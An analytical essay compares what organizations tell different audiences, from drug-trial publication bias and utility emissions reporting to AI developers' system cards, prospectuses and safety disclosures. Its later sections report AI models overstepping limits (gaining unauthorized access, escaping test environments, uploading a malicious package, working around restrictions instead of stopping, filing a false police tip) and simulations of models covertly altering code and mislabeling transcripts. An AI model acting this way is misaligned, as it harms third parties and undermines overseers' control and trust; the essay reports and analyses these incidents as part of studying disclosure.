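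The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit can be split in the same way. The average advantage over placebo, measured in standard deviations, was 0.31 in all the FDA's data, 0.37 in the FDA's data for the published trials alone, and 0.41 in the journal articles. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way the articles reported the other trials accounts for roughly 0.04. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined each drug's trials, but the journals overstated the benefit of every drug, by 11% to 69%.

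In each of the 11 rewritten trials, the main outcome planned in advance showed no significant benefit. Two articles placed that result below a more favorable one, and nine left it out. A doctor reading one of those nine could not have discovered the omission without the FDA's file.

Drug companies may not be responsible for all of this. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished. Poor quality is a less convincing explanation, because companies with ample resources ran the trials to international guidelines, and the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (a median of 146 patients against 153). Rejection by journals also can't easily explain why some published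 articles changed a trial's main outcome. Editors who prefer positive results may have given authors a reason to make the change, but the authors knew which outcome they had originally planned to report.

An article can also report the planned outcome correctly and still draw a favorable conclusion. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74 and tracked whether and how all 105 were published. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Of those, 27 were never published, and 10 were published as positive after outcomes were omitted or switched. The other 15 were published as negative, but five of their abstracts concluded that the treatment was effective.

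Reporting later improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of them positive, and journals published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published with their disappointing results intact, six were not published, and two appeared only in a joint article with a favorable conclusion. Journals therefore reported 47% of the non-positive trials faithfully, compared with 8% in the 2008 count (or 11% in the 2022 paper's slightly different count of the same older trials).

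The joint article, on the drug desvenlafaxine, covered two trials, neither of which had found a significant benefit. It combined them and reported a significant benefit after using a different method from the planned one to allow for patients who dropped out. When Turner and colleagues combined the trials using the planned method, the benefit was only 0.10 standard deviations and could easily have arisen by chance. The article did report each trial's non-significant result, but not until the fifth page of its results section.

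For the newer drugs, the average benefit was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, so the exaggeration was half what it had been for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues compared only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Compulsory registration of trials may have helped, but so may lawsuits and the publicity about antidepressants. The improvement also depends on the decisions of very few companies. None of the five non-positive trials of vilazodone were published, while all five non-positive trials of the two drugs approved in 2013 were.

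These figures measure whether the drugs work. The evidence on safety is more limited, but Turner and colleagues cite their earlier study of the older antidepressants, which found that journal articles often reported serious adverse events incompletely and in ways that did not match the FDA's information.

### Greenhouse gas emissions in two records

US electric utilities also reported to two places, but under very different rules. From 1994 they could report cuts in greenhouse gases to a voluntary public registry run by the Department of Energy. They had to report their fuel use to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. A company officer and an independent accountant both had to certify the fuel figures, and errors could bring significant penalties. Since utilities had no practical way to capture carbon at the time, researchers could calculate actual emissions from the fuel used.

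*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) found that utilities in the US Department of Energy's voluntary greenhouse gas registry reported reductions while their combined emissions rose. Utilities that stayed out reduced their emissions. Joining the registry had no significant effect on a company's carbon emissions per unit of electricity.

The registry's rules let utilities do this without making a false statement. A utility could report on the whole company or on a single project, and could compare its emissions with a past year or with a hypothetical level. Suppose its emissions rose from 10 million tons to 10.4 million because demand grew, but would have reached 10.7 million without a new efficiency project. It could report a reduction of 0.3 million tons, which is true of the project but misleading about the company. According to University of Michigan's *Power companies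 turn on the greenwash* (2007), a press release on an early version of the study, 323 of 550 reports came from companies whose emissions had increased. Thomas Lyon said in the release that the companies were taking advantage of lax rules, not lying.

The evidence on why companies joined is less certain. According to the press release, participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups, but the published paper reports that pressure from such groups made companies less likely to join.

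Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, found that many utilities in the registry overstated their reductions, but many others understated them. They studied 54 utilities between 1995 and 2003, with 396 yearly observations. They calculated the difference between each utility's reported and actual reductions as a percentage of the reported reduction. A utility that reported a cut of 10 and achieved 8 would score 20%, and one that achieved 12 would score −20%. The average score was 2.5% and the median 5.5%, and scores near zero were the most common.

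Kim and Lyon expected the direction to depend on which audience mattered most. A growing utility needs permits for new or modified plants, and regulators tend to treat companies with voluntary environmental programs more favorably. A utility in a deregulated market has lost its government-approved rate of return and must worry more about its investors, who may regard environmental spending as waste. Kim and Lyon cite research in which share prices fell by about 1% when companies announced voluntary emissions cuts.

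The results fit this explanation. Growing utilities overstated their reductions more, while deregulated utilities tended to understate theirs, especially when profits were low. In a state with no members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, an extra 1% of growth was associated with 63.2% more overstatement. At the average membership, about 1.7 per 1,000 residents, the figure fell to 22.6%. The estimates for profits are much less precise. In one version of the analysis, a $1 billion fall in a deregulated utility's profit was associated with 15.7% more understatement. In another, which let the effect vary with Sierra Club membership, the figure was 133.4% at the average membership.

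Growth could produce part of this pattern with no change in how a utility reports. A utility that generates more electricity usually burns more fuel, which widens the gap between what it reports for its projects and its total emissions. Kim and Lyon controlled for changes in emissions and found no significant difference between utilities that reported on projects and those that reported on the whole company. The moderating effect of environmental groups also suggests that managers had some choice. Lyon said in University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely", but he and Kim inferred which audience managers had in mind from each company's circumstances. They didn't observe a utility sending one claim to its regulators and another to its investors.

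A company can report a cut in emissions by selling a plant that keeps polluting under another owner. E&E News' *'Unrig the data.' How utilities embellish carbon cuts* reports that American Electric Power sold the Gavin coal plant but kept its emissions in the totals for earlier years. Under most accounting guidelines, the company would have removed them, because emissions are supposed to be counted under the plant's current owner. The sale therefore looked like a reduction, although Gavin emitted more carbon dioxide between 2017 and 2019 than all but six US power plants.

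Depoers, Jeanjean and Jerome (2016), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, compared the emissions figures that listed French companies published in their corporate reports with the figures the same companies gave the Carbon Disclosure Project, which collects climate data from companies on behalf of investors. The figures in the corporate reports were significantly lower. A shareholder, employee or journalist who read only the corporate report would therefore have got a more favorable impression of the company's emissions than an investor who used the project's data.

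The two documents may cover different emissions. A company might count only emissions from its own chimneys and vehicles in one, and add those from its suppliers or the electricity it buys in the other. The consultancy Carbone 4 notes that researchers cite methods and scope in particular as reasons why published emissions are hard to compare. Different scopes could explain the whole gap without any intention to mislead, but a company still benefits if it chooses the narrower scope for its more widely read document.

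Depoers and colleagues also found that companies explained the methods behind their corporate figures in more detail when the two documents disagreed. They suggest that companies do this to make their figures more credible across the two channels. An honest company with a good reason for the difference would do the same. The explanation helps only readers who understand it, and readers who don't know about the second figure have no reason to look for an explanation.

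### Taxable income and reported income

Companies routinely report one profit figure to shareholders and another to the tax authority. Much of the gap comes from the law, so this is a less clear case of telling two audiences different things than it appears.

Suppose a company buys a machine for $100 million and would earn $60 million a year before counting its cost. In its accounts, the company spreads the cost over the ten years it expects to use the machine, so it reports a profit of $50 million a year to shareholders. If tax law lets it deduct the cost over five years, its taxable income is $40 million a year for the first five years and $60 million a year for the next five. The tax rule is meant to encourage investment, and the gap it creates in the first five years reverses in the next five, so both sets of figures total $500 million.

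Other legal differences between a company's reported profit and its taxable income never reverse. Interest on most US municipal bonds counts as income in a company's accounts but is exempt from federal income tax. Most fines reduce reported profit but not taxable income. The two figures may also cover different businesses, because a multinational's accounts include foreign subsidiaries that don't belong on its US tax return.

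A researcher looking for slanted reports has to remove these items before interpreting what remains. Suppose a company reports a profit of $50 million and taxable income of $30 million. If faster deductions explain $12 million of the $20 million gap and exempt interest explains another $3 million, $5 million remains unexplained. That $5 million could reflect optimistic estimates that managers made in the accounts to please shareholders, an aggressive scheme to reduce tax, or both. It could also reflect a legal rule that the company followed and the researcher overlooked.

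Large US corporations must file a schedule with their tax return that reconciles, item by item, the profit they report to shareholders with their taxable income. Shareholders get a note on taxes in the annual accounts, but not the return itself. Only the tax authority therefore sees a full explanation of the gap, and this difference between the audiences matters more than the different profit figures they see.

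### One set of accounts for opposed audiences

A company can't always give each audience a different figure. If its regulator and investors read the same accounts, but it wants them to reach opposite conclusions, it has to choose which audience to favor.

When American producers complain about foreign competition, the US International Trade Commission investigates whether imports have injured them, and low profits support their case for protection. Jones (1991), in *Earnings Management During Import Relief Investigations*, tested whether managers reduced their reported profits to strengthen that case. She looked at accruals, the part of profit that doesn't come from cash received or paid in the same year, such as a provision for customers who may not pay. Managers have some discretion over accruals. Jones estimated how large each company's accruals should have been from changes in its sales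 and the size of its plant and equipment, and treated the rest as discretionary. Discretionary accruals reduced profits by more than expected in the year the commission completed its investigation.

However, a company under pressure from imports may report lower profits because its customers are failing or its unsold stock has lost value. A model that relies on sales and equipment can misclassify these genuine losses as manipulation, and companies seeking import protection are likely to have more of them than most.

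More recent European evidence suggests that a second audience affects what companies report. *Earnings Management During Antidumping Investigations in Europe* (Godsell, Welker and Zhang, 2017) studied companies that asked the European Union to act against unfairly cheap imports. These companies also reduced their reported profits around the start of an investigation, but those raising money from shareholders or lenders did so less. *Telling a Tale for a Tariff*, a Smith School of Business interview about the study, attributes this to companies wanting import relief without hurting their share price. Private companies, which have no share price or stock analysts to worry about, reduced their reported profits more.

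This supports the idea that investors restrain what a company tells a regulator, as in cheap-talk models where a speaker is honest with one audience because another is also listening. But healthier companies, which can raise money more easily, may have had fewer genuine losses to report. Private companies may also face less demanding auditors and have more freedom to adjust their profits for any purpose.

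Labor unions give managers another reason to look less profitable, because unions tend to negotiate higher wages after good years. *Labor Unions and Management's Incentive to Signal a Negative Outlook* (Bova, 2013) found that unionized companies were more likely than others to miss analysts' average earnings forecast. Managers usually try hard to avoid missing the forecast because it disappoints investors, so a deliberate miss would mean accepting that disappointment in order to tell workers that times are hard.

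However, unionized companies differ from others in many ways. They may find it harder to cut wages or jobs when sales fall, which would make them miss more forecasts even if their managers were trying to meet them. A comparison between companies can't easily rule this out.

*Do Managers Withhold Good News from Labor Unions?*, a study of South Korean companies, gives better evidence of intent because it examines the timing of announcements. It reports that companies with stronger unions disclosed information less often, especially when they had good news. They held back good news during wage negotiations and released it gradually afterwards. A permanent difference between unionized and other companies can't explain this timing. Korean companies must also disclose how many union members they employ. American companies don't, as Institutional Investor's *Five Questions Do Companies Hide Good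 News During Labor Talks* explains, and US census data give only industry averages, which are a poor guide to any one company.

Managers may have an innocent reason to wait, since they can't forecast profits confidently until they know what wages they will pay, but that uncertainty should delay bad news as well as good. Investors who sell shares during the negotiations also do so without the good news, even though the company had no wish to mislead them.

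### Which lever each case shows

Most of the cases involve more than one lever. For example, an article that omits a drug trial's planned outcome withholds a result, and if it presents another outcome as the main one, it also offers a favorable interpretation. In the table, "opposed incentives" means that the company wants different audiences to draw different conclusions from the same published figure.

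| Case | Main lever | What the evidence can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished antidepressant trials | Withholding | Companies that never submitted a trial from journals that rejected it |
| Antidepressant trials rewritten as positive | Withholding and interpretation | Pressure from journals from the company's wish to promote the drug |
| Utilities' emissions registry | Interpretation, through the choice of project and baseline; opposed incentives | A slanted claim from a fair account of one project |
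| French companies' emissions | Interpretation, through the choice of scope | Tailoring from inconsistent methods |
| Taxable and reported income | None for the part created by law | Optimistic accounts from aggressive tax planning |
| Import-relief investigations | Opposed incentives | Deliberately low profits from real injury |
| Missed forecasts at unionized companies | Opposed incentives | A deliberate miss from less flexible costs |
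| Korean wage negotiations | Withholding | Bargaining tactics from uncertainty about wages |

The antidepressant studies are the strongest evidence that two audiences received different accounts of the same results, because the FDA had records of every trial and its planned outcome. In the import-relief and union studies, both audiences could read the same accounts, so these studies are evidence that the audience a company chooses to address affects what it tells everyone.

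All these researchers measured what organizations reported, not what their audiences believed. Turner and colleagues did not ask doctors how well they thought antidepressants worked, and some doctors may have discounted the almost uniformly positive results in journals. But a doctor who suspected that trials were missing would still have needed the FDA's files to find out how many. For eight of the 12 older drugs, Turner's team had to get those files from colleagues who had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act.

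## What AI developers tell regulators, customers, investors and the public

The FDA collects the results of the trials behind a new drug, but no US regulator collects the results of every test an AI developer runs. Outsiders can still compare the documents a developer writes for different readers. This shows where the developer's accounts differ, but not what it left out of every document.

### Where developers report

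As of December 2026, a large AI developer has at least eight ways to tell people about safety.

| Channel | Main readers | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Researchers, journalists, technical customers | Everything in it |
| Risk report | Researchers and policymakers | Everything except redacted passages |
| Threat intelligence report | Governments, security teams, other developers | The cases the developer selects |
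| Confidential submission | A regulator or a chosen reviewer | Nothing, unless someone publishes it later |
| Securities filing | Investors | Everything, once it is public |
| Procurement forms and contracts | Businesses and government agencies | Some forms, few contracts |
| Launch posts and advertising | Customers and the public | Everything |
| Testimony and speeches | Lawmakers and diplomats | Most of it |

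A system card accompanies a particular model, while a risk report covers a developer's models over a period. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began its series with the *Risk Report* (2026) for February and followed it with a second report in August. Anthropic's threat intelligence reports describe how people have misused its models. According to Allison-Hope and Wallace, the September 2026 edition covered a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

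Developers can give some readers more information than others, or give it to them sooner. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Pilot Risk Report* (2025) for the public but showed the full text to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and asked METR whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic (2026) also gave the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026, and filed the public version on October 26, so the SEC's staff had a draft nearly five months before most investors could read one. The SEC's review does not guarantee accuracy. The cover of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carries a notice that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate.

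A public report can also change after people have read it. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it clarified that its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Anthropic listed the change at the front of the document, but someone who read only the first version could have believed the testing went further than it did.

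### One model in several documents

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic published launch posts, system cards, a risk report and its prospectus, so its documents are unusually easy to compare. This comparison centers on Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1. Only vetted users can get Mythos 5.1 directly, but everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

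The table compares how four documents describe two risks. One is misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The other is that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. Some of the differences may come from the documents' dates and scope. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers only Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. The August risk report, reviewed in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), covers the months before those models' release. The prospectus, quoted at length in Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), covers the whole company. The launch post, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), announces the next version.

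| Document | Misalignment | AI doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report, August | Risk raised from "very low" to "low" | Risk still "low", but with less conviction |
| System card, September | Risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low" | Risk low; the model is "well below" Anthropic's researchers and engineers |
| Prospectus, October | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Models write "a large and growing share" of Anthropic's code and increasingly do its research |
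| Launch post, November | The opening describes safeguards against misuse; a later section covers alignment | The opening reports that the models helped engineers with "otherwise-infeasible" software migrations |

The system card rates how likely a catastrophe is, while the prospectus passages describe what one might involve. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are may decline because the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques. These warnings are consistent with a rating of "low", but a reader needs both the probability and the size of the harm to decide whether a risk is acceptable. If the harm from a catastrophe were 999 times the benefit of a safe model, release would be acceptable under the threshold formula only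 if the risk were no higher than 0.1%, and a risk rated "low" could be well above or below that.

The two accounts of AI research can also both be true, since a model can write most of a company's code and still be a worse researcher than the people who work there. But the system card emphasizes the model's limits, while the prospectus emphasizes how much the company depends on it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that misalignment risk is still low but disputes Anthropic's decision that the new model has not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. The review cites METR's estimate that AI has made research at Anthropic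 about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times as fast. Anthropic had reported in September that METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 were consistent with its own assessment.

The word "safe" can refer to different risks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a launch post from June, described Fable 5 as a model the company had "made safe for general use". It explained that people could do serious damage with the model without safeguards, so a less capable model would answer queries on some topics. "Safe" here refers to what users might do with the model, while the "low" rating for misalignment refers to what the model might do itself. A customer could easily assume that "safe" covers both.

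Statements that differ in scope can look more contradictory than they are. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, according to Nolan. That estimate covers AI in general, whoever builds it, while the system card covers a particular model. Someone could believe both that today's model poses a low risk and that AI as a whole poses a high one.

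Anthropic has also described the same events in different ways. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic in September, judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The two descriptions are compatible, since a model can be reckless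 without pursuing a goal of its own, but the one in the prospectus sounds more reassuring.

Readers of the prospectus disagree about whether it exaggerates or minimizes the danger. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot", by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus covers little of the risk to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The risk section is much longer than Meta's, which had 15,600 words. But a prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares, and investors who lose money can sue over a material risk it left out, so harm to outsiders belongs in it mainly when it would also cost the company money.

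### Warnings that also advertise

A developer has reason to emphasize different things to different audiences. Lawmakers may give a developer more say over new rules if it seems worried and responsible. Customers want a product that works reliably, and investors want evidence that the company is ahead of its competitors. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may advance faster than the safety measures they need.

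A warning that a model is very dangerous can influence several audiences, because it also implies that the model is very capable. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports the accusation that the two companies benefit from their own warnings. In September 2026, as both companies prepared to sell shares to the public, their chief executives said that the most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Sarah Shoker, a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms, such as the use of AI in weapons. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

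An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's answer weakens the suspicion that it began issuing warnings to help sell its shares, although a company can benefit from the same message for years. OpenAI's answer may be stronger because a pause costs money, but the amount depends on how long the pause lasts and what work continues.

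A warning's credibility depends partly on what it might cost the company. Suppose that calling its model dangerously powerful adds 2 to a developer's value by impressing investors, and that strict regulation would cost it 10. Even a developer with an ordinary model gains from the claim if there is less than a 20% chance that regulation follows. When these companies issued their warnings, Trump was calling AI's risks to humanity a "HOAX", so strict federal rules may have seemed unlikely. That makes the warnings weaker evidence of danger than they would be under a government eager to regulate, but it doesn't make them false. The system cards and incident reports contain evidence that readers can assess whatever the company's motives.

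### What vendors tell public agencies

Customers often have to rely on forms that vendors fill in. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies one such form, the AI FactSheet of the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. Vendors write free-form answers to 23 questions about their system, including what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how they oversee it. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations have used the form.

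Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and analyzed the 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed by October 2025. Two experts scored each answer from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure). The FactSheets did best on what the system was for and where it should be used, with 16 of the 39 receiving the top score. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data, which some vendors described only as "proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images".

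Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 contained no performance results, although the form includes a question about performance. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a way of measuring performance but included no numbers. Other FactSheets gave a figure without enough detail to interpret it, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a city couldn't compare two products on the same test. One vendor answered the performance question by reporting a 70% to 90% reduction in the time staff spent writing reports, which may help a buyer estimate savings but doesn't show how often the reports are wrong.

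The interviews suggest why vendors disclosed so little. Many agencies wanted the FactSheet to help them judge quality and risk, but vendors often treated it as an advertisement because the coalition publishes many FactSheets in a searchable registry where other potential customers can find them. One vendor said they wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on their product. Some agency staff encouraged the sales approach by asking how the product would solve their problem and showing no interest in how it worked. Vendors also worried about lawsuits, competitors and misinterpretation.

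Both sides also described the form as the start of a conversation. An agency employee said one vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the agency not to use the form to catch it out. Some customers, especially those who know what to ask, may therefore get the missing details in private. A small city with no technical staff would then be at a disadvantage even if it received the same FactSheet as everyone else.

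These vendors sell tools for jobs such as processing building permits, and most of those interviewed came from small companies, so the results may not apply to frontier developers. Kuehnert and colleagues also scored how much the vendors disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true. They didn't compare the FactSheets with internal test records or with what the vendors told other customers.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

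A customer who distrusts a vendor's own tests can look at a public ranking, but a developer may have selected the results there too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's ranking measures users' preferences, not safety. Some developers could test several private versions of a model on the site and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

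If all 27 versions were equally good and chance alone gave their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would average about 20 points above the versions' true level. Real versions also differ in quality, so choosing the best one is partly ordinary product development. As with repeated safety tests, readers can allow for luck only if they know how many versions the developer tested.

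LMArena, which ran the ranking, replied that a developer doesn't treat its competitors unfairly by submitting more models for testing. It also argued that publishing scores for unreleased models would make no sense because nobody else could test them. New votes on a model after its release should gradually remove the effect of luck from its score, but they don't measure the model customers get if the leaderboard lists a different one. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model it released. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

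### Longer reports and lower transparency scores

Anthropic's safety documents have quickly become longer. Its report on the Claude 3 models in March 2024 had about 40 pages, and its system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had about 120. The August 2026 risk report had 186 pages and was published in addition to the system cards. Longer documents have room for more evidence, but they also make readers more dependent on whoever summarizes them. The review on ai.rud.is, for example, summarizes the changes for readers who don't have time for the whole report.

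Even a long risk report may not cover every important risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the August report deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and that this list is not exhaustive. The report does not cover, for example, a chatbot's effect on a teenager.

A report is also less useful if it appears after people have started using the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish its model card until about three weeks later, so early users had to decide without the card whether to trust the model.

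Broader measures suggest that developers have not become more transparent as these reports have grown longer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they disclosed about matters such as data, computing power, risks and use. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition used different criteria and included different companies, which may explain part of the fall. The index also covers much more than safety, so a developer can publish detailed safety tests and still score poorly for keeping its training data secret.

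### Did safety claims mislead consumers?

US authorities are examining whether developers' own records contradict what they told consumers. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. A day earlier, executives from several of these companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. The investigation had begun in the summer. The FTC has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026), and has reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

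The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices without a law specific to AI. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair only if the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

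Much therefore depends on who received a claim. Brinsa, a consultant, gives the example of a company whose test prompt tells a model that it has no internet access when it does. This is an error in the test, not an advertisement. But a sales presentation promising a business customer that AI agents run in "contained" environments might be a claim that the company has to support with evidence. Because the legal test concerns what a reasonable consumer would understand, an accurate warning deep in a technical report may not correct a misleading advertisement.

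On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. The states also accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable and appropriate for teenagers, according to Kampmark's *Defective Products* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans".

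OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product, that no system can be perfect, and that it would keep adding safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger restrictions and parental controls. The new features could show that OpenAI takes the risks seriously, but they don't establish whether its earlier statements were accurate.

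Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that they ignored internal and external safety warnings. California sued OpenAI in November and accused it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could put the public at risk, according to the Associated Press' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

These are allegations. A harmful conversation would not by itself prove deception, because a company can honestly describe a product as generally safe and still have it fail in rare cases. The states' case would be stronger if OpenAI's records showed that it knew the failures were common, or that it had no good evidence for its claims. If the states obtain those records through the lawsuits, they could compare OpenAI's public account with an internal one, which outside researchers lack.

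### Developers that publish damaging findings

Developers also reveal things that make them look bad, sometimes when outsiders would have been unlikely to find out. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that, in some tests, two of its models had knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, including an Anthropic researcher, published simulations in which models from across the industry covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabeled transcripts. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.

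The cybersecurity incidents are more serious because they affected other organizations. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its records and reported nine days later that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. The two it could reach had not noticed. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. According to Brinsa, the package ran on 15 real systems.

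Anthropic could probably have kept its first three incidents quiet for longer, so its decision to report them is evidence that developers don't hide everything damaging. But OpenAI's disclosure had given outsiders a reason to ask whether other developers had similar incidents. In Dye's model, silence is less attractive when the audience is more suspicious, so OpenAI's disclosure may have made Anthropic's more likely. The earliest incidents had been in Anthropic's logs since April, but Anthropic says it found them only in July, so the delay may have been due to weak monitoring rather than a choice to stay silent.

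Anthropic described the incidents in a separate post and also changed its main safety assessment. In the September system card, it raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. The models had run with reduced safeguards, though, and Anthropic says its standard ones would have blocked what happened. A customer might therefore reasonably give the incidents less weight than someone whose systems could be exposed to the next test.

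In October Anthropic voluntarily published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. One model had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

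The published incidents don't show how often models evade restrictions. Brinsa cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had done so or tried to. Most are not known to have caused harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke this behavior. Developers run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low failure rate would produce many cases. To calculate that rate, outsiders would need the number of tests and a consistent definition of failure.

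In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring because Anthropic had disclosed alarming information that it didn't have to. His judgment assumed that Anthropic wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". A report that contains bad news is more believable than one that contains none, but a developer can admit to moderate failures and withhold severe ones. The developers that disclose the most also give critics, regulators and opposing lawyers the most material to use against them. If developers that disclose little face fewer questions, others will have less reason to publish bad results.

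## What standardized reporting has changed in finance, medicine and mining

If every developer had to publish the same types of results, none would draw extra criticism for being the only one to reveal its failures. Governments already impose such rules on listed companies, mine owners and the sponsors of drug trials. Researchers have estimated the effects by comparing reports from before and after a rule took effect, or by comparing organizations the rule covers with those it doesn't. The rules use five tools, often together.

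| Tool | Lever it blocks | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed content: a list of facts every report must contain | Withholding the listed facts | Withhold anything else, or play the listed facts down |
| Fixed metrics, with a reconciliation between custom and standard figures | Interpretation that relies on a flattering measure | Classify costs or failures so that the measure looks better |
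| Registration of a test and its main outcome before results exist | Withholding a bad test unnoticed, or changing its outcome afterwards | Design an easy test |
| Simultaneous release to all audiences | Private messages | Give everyone the same slanted account |
| Assurance by an outsider | Cheap talk, because someone can check the claim | Choose the wording and emphasis of accurate facts |

### Mine-safety records in financial reports

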